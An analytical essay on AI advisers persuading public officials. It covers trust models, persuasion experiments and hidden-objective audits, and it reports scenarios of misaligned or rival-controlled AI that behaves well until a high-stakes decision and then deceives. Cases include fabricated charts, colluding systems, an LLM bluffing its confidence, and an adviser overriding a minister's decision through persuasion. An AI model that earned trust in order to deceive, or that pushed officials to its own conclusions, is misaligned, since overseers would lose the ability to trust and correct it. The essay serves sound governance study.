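# Would letting aligned AI persuade officials weaken defences against other AI persuaders?

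## The argument in steps and the terms it uses

AI persuasion of public officials becomes a problem in AI governance once AI systems advise people in power, as they have begun to do. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 forum essay, recounts that in January of that year the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the chatbot Grok would join Google's generative AI on the Pentagon's network. A more capable adviser could persuade a reluctant minister to make a wise decision. One objection is that governments that accept this would become easier for AI systems with bad aims or hostile owners to persuade.

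In an invented case, a minister must decide whether a company may put a powerful new AI system in charge of the national electricity grid before winter. The minister's AI adviser has studied the test results and is confident that the deployment is dangerous and should wait six months. The minister has read the brief and asked sensible questions, but has refused to wait because a delay would be expensive and an election is coming. The adviser has worked with this minister for two years and could very probably change the minister's mind by choosing its arguments and timing carefully. If the adviser is right about the danger, should it do this?

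### Why anyone would want an AI system to persuade a minister

A common view about the future of AI depends on leaders taking this kind of advice. On this view, the only problem we need to solve before superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything) is alignment, or getting the system's aims right. If the first superintelligence has the wrong aims, it takes over and our other preparations make no difference. If it has the right aims, we can ask it what to do about engineered pandemics, arms races and other threats.

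In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper from the research group Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse accept a fair amount of this. They see limited value, for instance, in paying people to search for drug candidates by hand if AI will soon do it far faster. But they also list cases where waiting fails. Some dangers arrive before AI's help does. Some agreements are possible only beforehand. The US and China might agree now to share the gains from superintelligence, but a country that has already won the race has little reason to. Waiting can also fail because AI's advice helps only if someone acts on it.

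On that last point, MacAskill and Moorhouse do not expect much of leaders by default. Procurement rules and privacy worries may keep the best systems out of government offices at key moments. Where the systems are available, leaders may be unfamiliar with them or distrust them. Leaders may also expect to dislike the advice "even if it's correct", and follow only what appeals to them. MacAskill and Moorhouse support this with an analogy to human advice. Any official could listen to impartial experts today, but acquaintance, loyalty and ideological agreement heavily influence whom officials choose. The analogy is weak evidence about AI, though the habit it describes is familiar and the grid minister has it.

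The reluctance does more harm when technology changes quickly. The same paper predicts that AI will fit a century of technological change into about a decade, while ministers still think and hold meetings at the same pace. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours instead of thirteen days. A minister who would need a year to come round unaided may not have that long.

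More information may not solve the problem either. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill contrasted a future in which leaders get excellent AI advice with one in which they barely use it and stay sceptical. Earlier, when discussing the moral claims of digital minds, he said his main worry was that people would not care, whatever the facts turned out to be. He compared this to factory farming, where the facts are easy to find but change little.

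MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly propose slow remedies: removing bureaucratic obstacles, training officials on the tools early, building trust, and writing good rules for how AI advisers behave. The disputed remedy, letting the adviser persuade the minister, would be much quicker.

MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, imagine AI systems as the closest confidants of Gorbachev while hardliners pressed him to use force, or of Churchill when some around him wanted to negotiate with Hitler. They think such advisers could easily have made a major difference. They also give the main counterargument, which is that market forces and leaders' own priorities will matter far more than an adviser's nudges, and that someone bent on a course will usually ignore pushback. They think this limits the influence of AI advisers but doesn't remove it.

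Experiments give some reason to take the ability seriously. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and humans argue for UK policy positions in text chats with members of the public. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat, and AI moved it 4.6 points further. Among people who began opposed, 48% ended in support after talking to AI, against 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. Much of AI's advantage came from the amount of text it produced. When the researchers limited AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, it only tied with debaters who had had extra coaching.

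None of this evidence comes from ministers, who have staff, a party line and reasons to refuse. AI's lead over the humans was somewhat smaller among people who knew the issue well (5.4 points, against 7.0 among those who knew less), which suggests that officials might be harder to persuade. But the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the grid adviser has had two years, so it might have more influence.

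### What the words mean

An official is anyone who has public authority to make decisions, such as a minister, a legislator, a senior civil servant or a military commander. An aligned system is an AI system whose aims its developers and the public would endorse. A misaligned system pursues aims its developers did not intend. A rival-controlled system may work as its developers intended, but it serves a foreign state, a company or a faction whose interests conflict with the official's duty.

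Defences are anything that makes officials harder to mislead, including personal wariness, office procedures, laws and developers' rules for their AI systems. Some defences are norms, which are shared rules that people follow because they expect others to follow them and to disapprove of breaches. Norm erosion is the weakening of such a rule as breaches become common, accepted or hard to recognise.

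The grid adviser could do four different things. If the minister asks how often the new system failed in testing and the adviser gives the figure, it is answering. If it says that it would wait, explains why and leaves the matter there, it is advising. Under the draft rules in Forethought's exploratory note *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), an advising AI should disagree openly, give its reason and move on, because the decision belongs to the user. In one worked example, close to the minister's case, the head of an AI company asks whether to pause development after the safety team reports worrying signs in a new model. The note recommends that the AI offer middle options such as a 90-day pause with set criteria, name the biases that anyone in the job would have, and ask what evidence would make the chief executive stop, without picking an answer itself.

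Persuading starts when the adviser has already settled on delay and communicates in order to bring the minister there. It can be perfectly honest. It can also be perfectly wrong, as the usual way of measuring it makes plain. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) defines persuasive effectiveness as

$$J = \mu_T - \mu_0,$$

where $\mu_0$ is the listener's initial belief in whatever the speaker prefers and $\mu_T$ is that belief at the end of the conversation. Truth appears nowhere in the formula. The paper adds a separate requirement on methods, for which it sorts 42 persuasion strategies into 31 aligned and 11 misaligned ones. A speaker could meet that requirement and still, in good faith, argue for something false.

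Manipulation is harder to define. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says experts often define it as influencing people towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding. It contrasts this with rational persuasion, in which honest argument brings people to beliefs they authentically endorse. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) draws a similar line: persuasion can work through reasons a person consciously evaluates, whereas manipulation often hides the influencer's intentions or exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses. People disagree about where the line falls in practice. An adviser that shows the minister ten true facts in favour of delay and leaves out four against it has said nothing false, and the forum essay on misaligned AIs suggests that much AI persuasion would look like that. Almost everyone opposes manipulating ministers, so the interesting case is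 the one in which the grid adviser uses only true statements and fair arguments.

Superhuman persuasion means persuasion more effective than that of the best human persuaders, though not necessarily irresistible. By that standard, it already exists in text chat with the general public. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes set a much higher bar for what she called highly competent persuasion. In her test, people are warned that an AI system may lie and fake its sources, then talk to it for as long as they like. The system passes if about half of them trust it over their other sources for the next few days. The objection to persuading the minister does not depend on persuasion that strong.

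### The objection, step by step

1. Officials cannot reliably tell an aligned persuader from a misaligned or rival-controlled one.
2. A persuader's success is weak evidence that its claim is true.
3. Accepted exceptions for good persuaders weaken the shared rule against AI systems talking officials into decisions.
4. Good experiences with a good persuader lower an official's personal wariness.
5. Bad persuaders exploit both the weaker rule and the lower wariness.
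6. The resulting loss exceeds the gain from the good decisions.

The conclusion is that the adviser should state its view and stop there, even though the minister is about to make a mistake.

Step 1 describes what economists call pooling, where trustworthy and untrustworthy speakers behave alike, so their behaviour does not reveal which is which. The recommendation itself may not help to distinguish them, because a foreign state that wanted to hold back the country's industry might have its own system argue for the same six-month delay, with the same test results.

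Step 2 rules out another way of sorting good from bad, which is to trust whatever survives a hard argument. How well that works depends on the persuader's truth advantage, which is how much more often it succeeds with true claims than with false ones. A likelihood ratio can express this as the probability that the minister ends up convinced if the claim is true, divided by the probability if it is false. At a ratio of 1, the minister's being convinced is no evidence that the claim is true.

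The rule in step 3 already exists in places. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether AI models follow written behaviour rules, includes a sample answer that favours persuading people who resist, and labels that answer as bad. Similarly, banks tell customers that staff will never phone to ask for a password, a rule that protects customers only while it has no exceptions. If honest staff began to phone for passwords for good reasons, customers could no longer treat the request as proof of fraud. Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* (2026) describes the same problem for AI. Catching an AI system systematically nudging decision-makers towards deploying more powerful AI might once have provided clear evidence of misalignment, but there is an innocent explanation if good systems may act on their own view of the public interest.

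The nearest published account of steps 4 and 5 is the forum essay's story of a busy politician. The politician dismisses an AI system's concerns about an infrastructure bill, the state then spends $40 million on emergency repairs, and the politician learns to listen when the AI pushes back. Later the system falsely claims that a longtime human adviser is disloyal, and nothing distinguishes this claim from the sound advice before it. In the story, one misaligned system both earns the trust and abuses it. The objection also requires either that trust earned by one system carries over to another or that someone tampers with the trusted one.

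The first five steps are empirical. Researchers can test in experiments how well people tell persuaders apart, how much more often true claims persuade people than false ones do, and how good advice affects people's wariness. The claims about norm erosion and exploitation by hostile systems are also empirical, but they are forecasts for now, since no government has openly allowed AI systems to persuade its ministers and observed the results. Step 6 is partly a value judgement, because someone has to decide how many good decisions would outweigh one disastrous deception. That judgement also has to include the harm of too much resistance, since officials who learn to resist all arguments from AI will also resist the correct ones, a danger MacAskill and Moorhouse list separately.

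The argument depends on some steps more than others. If officials could reliably identify the aligned system, they could make an exception for it alone, and most of the remaining argument would fail. Much the same would happen if false claims almost never persuaded anyone. The erosion of the rule and the loss of personal wariness could each lead to the same harm independently, so refuting one would not refute the other.

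None of the six steps assumes that the aligned adviser makes mistakes. Better judgement on the adviser's part would therefore not answer this objection, though it would answer the separate worry that a well-meaning system could persuade people of something false. The grid adviser can be right about the danger, and in every later case, and the country is better off each time. The harm comes when another system approaches the same minister in the same way, after the minister has learned from the grid adviser that giving way turns out well.

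No single published work appears to make this whole argument. It combines claims that several authors made for other purposes, and some of them would reject its conclusion. The forum essay is about misaligned systems and does not address whether aligned ones should hold back. MacAskill and Moorhouse want leaders to use AI advice more, and sooner. Forethought's article comes closest to step 3. Forethought calls the muddied evidence "a real cost" but still concludes that AI systems should act for the public good without being asked, as long as they never deceive and never influence a decision without openly flagging and explaining their opinion.

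## Why officials cannot easily tell which AI adviser to trust

Forethought's conditions help the grid minister only if the minister can tell which AI systems keep to them. Two years of sound advice can't settle this, because a foreign state that controlled the adviser and wanted to influence one large decision would also have given sound advice for two years. Otherwise the minister would be unlikely to listen when that decision came. When trustworthy and untrustworthy advisers behave alike in this way, economists call it pooling, and in the 1980s they worked out much of how it operates among human advisers.

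### Why an enemy gives good advice

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) sets out the classic model. An adviser knows something that a decision-maker needs to know. The adviser is either a friend, who wants the decision-maker to choose well, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The decision-maker starts with only a guess about which. They interact over several rounds, some more important than others. In each round the adviser makes a report, and the decision-maker acts on it or ignores it and then learns the truth.

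In this model, a friend always tells the truth, but an enemy may lie. If the decision-maker believes the lie, the enemy gains something now, but the lie is then discovered and the decision-maker never listens again. If the enemy tells the truth, it helps someone it would rather harm but keeps its credibility for later. So it tends to tell the truth while the stakes are low and then cash in on its reputation, as Sobel describes it, by lying once a round is important enough to be worth losing all its later influence.

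An invented example shows how strong the reason to wait before lying can be. Suppose a rival-controlled system will advise the minister on nine routine questions and then on the grid, and the minister follows its advice until it is caught lying. The rival gains 1 unit from each routine mistake the minister makes, loses 1 from each good routine decision, and gains 50 from a mistake about the grid. If the system lies on the first question, the rival gains 1 unit and the minister stops following the system's advice. If it tells the truth nine times and then lies about the grid, the rival gains 50 − 9 = 41 units.

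The rival might worry that the minister will replace the system before the grid question comes up. If there is a 20% chance of that after each routine question, waiting is worth about 2.4 units on average, which is still more than 1. If the chance is 30%, waiting loses the rival more than a unit on average, so it does better to lie immediately. Replacing advisers often would therefore lead some enemies to reveal themselves early, while little is at stake. But the minister would also lose whatever a good adviser had learned in two years on the job.

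Trusting an adviser can also lead it to betray an official sooner. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) study a spy who has a secret source of intelligence but holds off using it in order to look ignorant. The target relaxes and acts more openly, which makes the intelligence more valuable, until the spy can no longer resist using it. Similarly, a minister who trusts an adviser could show it more drafts and ask it about bigger decisions, until one of those decisions is worth lying about.

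### How much a correct report proves

Let $p$ be the minister's belief that the adviser is a friend, and suppose that a friend's reports are always correct. Let $q$ be the chance that an enemy would have given a correct report too. After one correct report, Bayes' rule gives the new belief as

$$p' = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}.$$

A correct report is strong evidence of good faith if $q$ is small, but if $q$ is 1, then $p' = p$ and the minister has learned nothing. The table shows the minister's belief that the adviser is a friend, starting from an even chance.

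| Correct reports so far | If an enemy is right half the time | If an enemy is right 95% of the time | If an enemy is always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 51% | 50% |
| 5 | 97% | 56% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 63% | 50% |

In practice, the minister doesn't know how patient an enemy would be. Suppose the minister thinks there is a 50% chance that the adviser is a friend, a 25% chance that it is a careless enemy that lies half the time, and a 25% chance that it is a patient enemy that tells the truth until the day that matters most. Five correct reports raise the minister's belief that the adviser is a friend from 50% to 66%, but no number of further correct reports can raise it above 67%. A long record rules out the careless enemy but not the patient one, which is more dangerous.

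*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) works through a similar case, adapted from a game by David Kreps and Robert Wilson. A board has to fill a post, such as the chair of a trade union club, for five terms in a row. It can choose a safe candidate, who is worth 0.5 to it each term, or a more capable one, who is worth 1 in a term when they follow the board's preferred policy and 0 when they don't. The board thinks there is a one in three chance that the capable candidate shares its aims.

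For a single term, the board would pick the safe candidate. Over five terms, it starts with the capable one, who follows the board's policy for the first three terms whatever their real aims are. The board's belief that this candidate shares its aims stays at 1/3 during those terms, because a candidate with other aims would have behaved the same way. In the fourth term, a candidate with other aims defects with probability 1/2, so if the board sees no defection, its belief rises to 1/2. If the board picks the capable candidate again for the last term, one with other aims is certain to defect.

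The board's expected payoffs under this arrangement add up to about 4.2, compared with 2.5 from choosing the safe candidate every time. The board gains because an enemy posing as a friend does the same useful work as a friend. A hostile AI adviser that spent two years writing excellent briefs would also be useful during that time.

But that result depends on every term mattering equally. If the fifth term mattered fifty times as much as the others, a candidate with other aims would have far more reason to behave well in the fourth, and a board whose belief was still 1/3 should choose the safe candidate for the fifth. For the minister, that would mean using the AI adviser on routine questions but not on the grid. This protects the minister from an enemy, but it also gives up a friend's help when the minister needs it most.

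In Sobel's game, one false report exposes the enemy, but real advisers make honest mistakes, so an enemy's lies can pass for errors. Bénabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extend the model to advisers whose own information is unreliable, and find that they can mislead others repeatedly without ever being fully found out. Suppose a minister who is 90% sure of an adviser's good faith catches a false report. If a friend would be wrong 10% of the time and an enemy 30%, the minister should still be 75% sure. Reputation alone is therefore not enough to keep advisers honest, and Bénabou and Laroque conclude that restrictions on what insiders may trade could be necessary where truthfulness is hard to verify.

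### What the doubt does to a good adviser

In these models, friendly advisers tell the truth. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) lets them be strategic too, and its result casts doubt on whether good advisers can prove themselves by their behaviour. In one example, an expert advises a public official on a policy that benefits a special interest. The expert may want what the official wants, or may just want as much of the policy as possible.

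In this model, recommending more of the policy always lowers the expert's reputation, even if the recommendation turns out to be right, because a biased expert would have said the same. A good expert who will have useful advice to give next year therefore has a reason to shade this year's advice towards less of the policy. If next year matters enough, the good expert's attempt to look different from a biased one leaves the official learning nothing from either.

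In the grid case, a foreign state might also want the six-month delay, so an aligned adviser that recommends it will look slightly more like a foreign agent, whatever happens that winter. If the adviser cares enough about influencing the minister's later decisions, it has some reason to say that the deployment can go ahead, which is worse than saying nothing. Developers could try to train this motive out, so that the system reports what it believes regardless of its future influence, but the minister would have to take their word that they had succeeded.

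Morris doesn't think officials should therefore ignore reputation. Advisers who worry about their reputations give less biased advice if they are biased, and the official learns something about which advisers are good and which are biased. In some cases, either benefit can outweigh the loss of the information that good advisers hold back.

Even when an adviser doesn't shade its advice, doubt about its good faith makes its warnings less convincing. Suppose an adviser's information is right 90% of the time, danger and safety start out equally likely, and a biased adviser would always warn of danger. After a warning, a minister who is certain of the adviser's good faith should be 90% confident that the danger is real. By Morris's formula, a minister who sees only a 50% chance of good faith should be 63% confident. At 63%, a minister facing an election might well go ahead despite the warning.

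### Whether AI systems behave like the enemy in the model

The enemy in these models is patient and calculates perfectly. Present AI systems may lack both abilities. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) tests this with an AI agent that earns a fee whenever a user hands it a task. Before each task, the agent reports high or low confidence, and the user then delegates the task or does it herself. She doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how able it is.

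They prove that honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium, a stable pattern in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour. If the user assumed the agent was honest, she would blame bad luck for any failure after a confident report. The agent would then bluff, because bluffing would not damage its reputation for honesty.

The researchers then gave a language model the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task, so that misjudging its own ability could not explain any false confidence. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It also overstated its confidence on real tasks, where it had to estimate its own accuracy.

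The model inflated its confidence in nearly every situation, so it did not behave much like a patient enemy. Where theory predicted that it would always bluff, it sometimes didn't, and it seemed to underestimate how secure its reputation was. The bluffing destroyed 68% of what the user could have gained by delegating. A user who kept score of such a dishonest adviser would probably notice the bluffing, but would recover only some of that loss, because they still wouldn't know which confident reports to believe. Information that the reports no longer contained accounted for 71% of the loss.

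The experiment covers one model in a role that rewarded bluffing, so it shows little about how AI advisers behave without such a reward. For ministers, it matters at least as much that the user in the game can find out whether the agent could do a task only by delegating it. Many official decisions are like this. If the minister takes the adviser's warning and waits, nobody finds out whether the new system would have failed that winter, so nobody can tell from the record whether the warning was true.

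### The politician and the loyal aide

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes how an AI system's betrayal might look to the politician it advises. By the time the politician hears that a longtime adviser is disloyal, the AI system has a good record, including the warning about the infrastructure bill. The case against the adviser then builds over a month. The chief of staff mentions that the adviser has been working less than usual. A think tank publishes charts in which the adviser's foreign policy suggestions look consistently wrong. Constituents write in about an issue the adviser had said to ignore. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the AI system supplies the weakest counterarguments it can find.

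The charts are fabricated and some of the letters are synthetic. Six other sources support the accusation. They would be strong evidence if they were independent, but they all trace back to the same AI system, so together they are worth about as much as one source. The politician cannot easily see that they share an origin, because they arrive from different people in different formats.

The forum essay openly assumes a worst case. The system is trying hard to make officials believe particular falsehoods, perhaps because a foreign state tampered with its training. Different AI systems also collude, and nobody has put safeguards in place. The story therefore doesn't show how likely any of this is, but it is useful for working out which parts of the deception would remain under milder assumptions.

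Without collusion, the adviser could still make the accusation and slant its summaries, but it would have much more trouble with the think tank's charts. If the think tank used an independent AI system, its report would probably have cleared the aide, or at least not condemned them. According to the essay, a second system might expose the lie, but it probably would not try to, and it probably would not have been given access to the first one's work. Even if the two systems argued in front of the politician, the essay argues, the politician might be unable to decide, come to distrust all AI or pick a favourite. It also argues that officials who respond with general distrust will work more slowly and fall behind those who don't.

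A foreign state doesn't need AI systems to collude, though. It could tamper with the adviser's training and have the charts and letters made separately with ordinary tools. So dropping the assumption of collusion weakens the scenario in which a misaligned system acts for itself much more than it weakens the one in which the adviser is a rival's agent.

The assumption of no safeguards is too pessimistic for the US Congress, though perhaps only slightly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Congress's first AI guidance came out of a private meeting in 2024 between House officers, outside experts and about 150 chiefs of staff. One aide told the paper that staff still weren't supposed to put constituents' data into AI, and said of the other rules, "I don't know all of them." The rule the aide remembered protects data but doesn't help anyone judge the AI's advice.

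The House has also bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot, partly because officials thought it more secure to keep congressional work inside a single system. That is a reasonable protection against leaks, but it fits poorly with the essay's suggestion that governments should make it hard for copies of one AI system to coordinate across offices, for instance by avoiding large shared memories. If a whole legislature relies on one assistant, that assistant's aims matter more.

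The essay's choice of lie seems less convincing. An accusation against a longtime aide is unusual and personal, so it would stand out from the AI system's earlier advice, and most politicians would at least ask the aide about it. A slightly wrong failure rate in a technical annex on the grid would be a better test, because the minister has no old friend to ask about the figure and would probably never think to check it.

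### Spotting AI letters and impostors

In a survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff, 27% said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% a year earlier (Hawkins, 2026, *AI use surges among policymakers*). That put AI level with experts and web searches. Several researchers have studied how well officials recognise AI-written text, which should be easier than recognising an AI system's aims.

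Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran the best-known experiment in 2020 and describe it in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote letters to legislators from the left and the right on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. The researchers trained GPT-3, an early language model, on those letters and had it write similar ones. They then sent 32,398 emails to roughly 7,200 US state legislators, about five each, and counted the replies. Students had written some of the emails and GPT-3 the others.

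Overall, reply rates for the two kinds of letter differed by only 2%. They were almost identical on gun control and health. The machine's letters got slightly more replies on education, though the difference could easily be chance. They got fewer on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, but the gap was only about 4%.

Reply rates are an indirect measure, because some offices probably answer anything that looks like a constituent's letter, whether or not they believe a human wrote it. A few legislators did recognise machine-written letters. One letter introduced its author as Rebecca Johnson, "a single father raising a daughter". Kreps and Kriner expected mistakes like that to become rarer as models improved, and GPT-3 is now very old. In *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025) take it as established that legislators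 largely cannot tell machine-written messages from human ones. They study how AI changes political attitudes and behaviour more widely.

Fake comments used to be easier to detect because they often repeated the same text. In 2017, campaigners flooded the US Federal Communications Commission with comments about its internet rules. One campaign generated over eight million, and a student on the other side used a script to send seven million. Officials noticed because only 6% of the 21.7 million comments were unique, but a language model can word every comment differently.

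Ordinary people now use the same tools for ordinary reasons. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies' Workload* (2026), citing The Guardian, reported that about half the emails to one Labour MP's office involved some form of AI. Even a perfect detector would flag both a foreign influence campaign and a pensioner who wanted help with a complaint. Kreps and Kriner reported detection software that was close to 90% accurate, but knowing whether a message involved AI is less useful each year.

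Staff who can't tell real messages from fake ones could discount them all. Neblo (2025) told Congress that emails, polls and online petition forms can already seem less authentic to staff, although most people who contact Congress use such channels. Real constituents then lose influence because of the fakes, much as Morris's honest expert loses credibility because biased experts exist. Knowing that AI wrote a message doesn't seem to protect readers much either, as *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found with messages about public policy.

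Impersonation is a more direct attack. In 2025, someone used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and contacted foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, probably to get information or access to accounts. Senator Jim Risch told NOTUS that the trick probably wouldn't work on him, because he knew Rubio well and could say a couple of things that would expose an impostor.

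That is a good defence against impostors, and governments can build formal versions of it with passwords and secure lines, but it only establishes who is speaking. Risch has decades of ordinary human evidence about whether the real Rubio secretly works for someone else. The grid minister could confirm beyond doubt that a message came from the official AI adviser and still not know what aims the adviser has. A system with hidden aims can also earn a good reputation itself, without impersonating anyone.

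### Looking for hidden aims directly

Specialists might do better than ministers, because they can examine a system's internals and training instead of waiting for it to make a revealing mistake. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden aim, then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what the aim was. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its answers, did not.

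The result is encouraging for audits but not for ministers, who see what the fourth team saw and have less time and expertise. The test also covered only one model, and the researchers had planted the aim themselves, so they knew there was something to find and could tell when a team had found it. An auditor who finds nothing in a real government AI adviser has to decide whether the system has no hidden aim or the search was too shallow. Even if an audit finds a planted loyalty, developers may be unable to remove it, since the forum essay says they currently struggle to train such loyalties out.

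### When a track record is good evidence

Track records still have some value. Sobel's model also explains why people can sensibly keep up long relationships without binding contracts, and most working relationships in government are like this. An official who refused to trust anyone whose good behaviour might be strategic couldn't trust human colleagues either. A record is informative when the enemy would have found it hard to produce or would have had to give something up to produce it, and that depends on the kind of work.

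It helps if the questions officials ask have similar stakes. In the earlier example, an enemy gains by waiting because the question about the grid matters as much as fifty routine ones. If every question mattered about equally, an enemy would have much less reason to wait, and the most harm it could do before being discovered would be roughly one ordinary bad decision. Officials can tolerate that, as they do with human advisers who turn out to be unreliable.

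The outcomes also have to be checkable. If an adviser forecasts electricity demand for next Tuesday, the minister's staff can check the forecast on Wednesday. After a few hundred forecasts, they know the adviser's accuracy quite precisely and can rely on it for similar forecasts without having to determine its ultimate goals. Advice about whether to trust a person or postpone a project rarely produces such a clear result.

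Officials are best protected when an AI adviser cannot tell which questions matter, because a hostile adviser then can't save its lies for the important ones. If it lies on 5% of all questions, staff who check 59 answers at random have a 95% chance of catching at least one lie. If it lies on only one question in a thousand, staff would need to check about 3,000 answers for the same chance. But those rare lies would mostly fall on trivial questions, so the adviser would gain little from them.

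A capable adviser with access to the minister's papers can usually identify which questions matter from the election date, the draft announcement and the number of people copied into the email. Staff would struggle to make a question about handing the national grid to a new AI system before winter look as routine as a request for a demand forecast.

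## What being persuaded says about whether the adviser is right

A minister who can't find out whom an adviser works for could still ask whether the case for delaying the grid deployment is convincing. This seems reasonable, since a foreign agent may give a sound argument and a loyal aide a poor one, and it works well if true claims convince the minister much more often than false ones do. But if a skilled persuader could have made the opposite case just as convincing, the minister learns how skilled the persuader is and very little about the grid.

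### The likelihood ratio

Written out for a given listener and persuader, the likelihood ratio is

$$L = \frac{P(\text{convinced} \mid \text{the claim is true})}{P(\text{convinced} \mid \text{the claim is false})}.$$

Once the listener is convinced, Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier odds that the claim is true by the ratio $L$. If those odds were even and $L$ is 3, they become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

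Skilled persuasion pushes the ratio towards 1, even if the persuader is no better at defending false claims than true ones. Suppose the minister, left alone, would accept 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones. A persuader now argues for every claim and wins the minister over on a share $k$ of those the minister would have rejected, where $k$ is the same for true and false claims. The minister then accepts $0.7 + 0.3k$ of the true claims and $0.3 + 0.7k$ of the false ones.

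| Share of rejections the persuader reverses ($k$) | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an accepted claim is true, if half of all claims are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 30% | 2.3 | 70% |
| 50% | 85% | 65% | 1.3 | 57% |
| 90% | 97% | 93% | 1.04 | 51% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |

The minister's own judgement is equally good in every row, but it decides fewer cases as the persuader improves. Eventually the minister accepts everything, so acceptance gives no information about whether the adviser is right.

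Suppose instead that the minister already knows that the adviser is honest, arguing only for what it believes, and that it is right 90% of the time. The minister should be 90% confident as soon as the adviser states its view. At a ratio of 1.3, being convinced by its arguments raises that to 92%. Nearly all the useful information was in the adviser's one-sentence recommendation, so persuasion matters only because this minister would otherwise ignore it.

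### A quiz with paid persuaders

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) measured both parts of the ratio. They recruited 1,242 people online, of whom 888 took a ten-question quiz and the rest acted as persuaders. Each question had two possible answers and concerned trivia, an illusion or a forecast. Some people took the quiz alone, while others chatted during it with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from 2024.

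For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading them. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful".

Listeners followed Claude 88.6% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 45.7% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. If half of all persuaders are truthful, then out of 1,000 claims, listeners accept 443 of the 500 true ones and 228 of the 500 false ones, so 66% of the claims they accept are true. If only a fifth of persuaders are truthful, listeners accept 177 true claims and 365 false ones, and 33% of what they accept is true. They judge arguments equally well in both cases, but hear many more false ones in the second. A minister who doesn't know which advisers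 have hidden aims doesn't know which case applies.

Even the ratio of 1.9 overstates what the arguments contributed, because the quiz takers already knew some of the answers. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. If someone had secretly picked an answer to each question, these people would have agreed with the pick 70.2% of the time when it was right and 29.8% of the time when it was wrong, a ratio of about 2.4. Claude's arguments therefore made agreement a weaker sign that an answer was right than it would have been without any persuasion.

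Quiz takers followed human persuaders 85.1% and 35.4% of the time, which left the ratio at about 2.4. The study also reports accuracy scores, which don't quite match these rates. Those scores give lower ratios, about 1.8 for Claude and 2.1 for humans, so the comparison with the solo group has the same result with either set of figures.

The same data show that a strong persuader's failure is more informative. Quiz takers rejected 54.3% of Claude's false claims but only 11.4% of its true ones. If half of its claims are true, a claim that someone rejects after hearing Claude's best case for it has an 83% chance of being false. A minister who had studied the adviser's case and was unconvinced would therefore have a fairly good reason to doubt it. But the grid minister has refused because delay is expensive and an election is coming, so the refusal is not evidence about whether the new system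 is safe.

Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on. On the first question, it was about 13 points more persuasive than the humans, and it lost about one point with each further question. Most of the decline came when it argued for wrong answers, where compliance fell by about 1.6 points per question. When it argued for right answers, the drop was small enough that it could have been chance. On those trends, the ratio would have risen from about 1.7 on the first question to about 2.2 on the tenth.

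Some quiz takers seem to have noticed when Claude argued for a wrong answer. After it did so and they stayed at least 80% confident of the right one, they followed it 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader made no clear difference. This is encouraging for people who know the subject well enough to notice a bad argument, but Claude was arguing for wrong answers about half the time. The minister would have far fewer chances to catch a hostile adviser that lied once in two years.

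### When the listener starts out opposed

A quiz taker could follow Claude because they already agreed with it. The grid minister disagrees with the adviser, so a closer test would look only at people whose minds the AI has to change. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In four experiments, they asked students and online participants 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and recorded their answers and confidence. An adviser then discussed five of the questions with each person, for up to five minutes each. In most cases, the adviser was an AI model that the researchers had told which answer to defend.

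In 677 pooled conversations, the AI argued against the person's first answer, and its earlier record gave no clue to whether it was right this time. It persuaded people 81% of the time when its answer was true and 71% of the time when it was false, a ratio of about 1.1. If half of persuaders were truthful, someone who changed their mind would have a 53% chance of having moved to the true answer.

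| Who argued | Convinced when the claim was true | Convinced when it was false | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (Liu and colleagues) | 70.2% | 29.8% | 2.4 |
| Paid humans (Liu and colleagues) | 85.1% | 35.4% | 2.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Liu and colleagues) | 88.6% | 45.7% | 1.9 |
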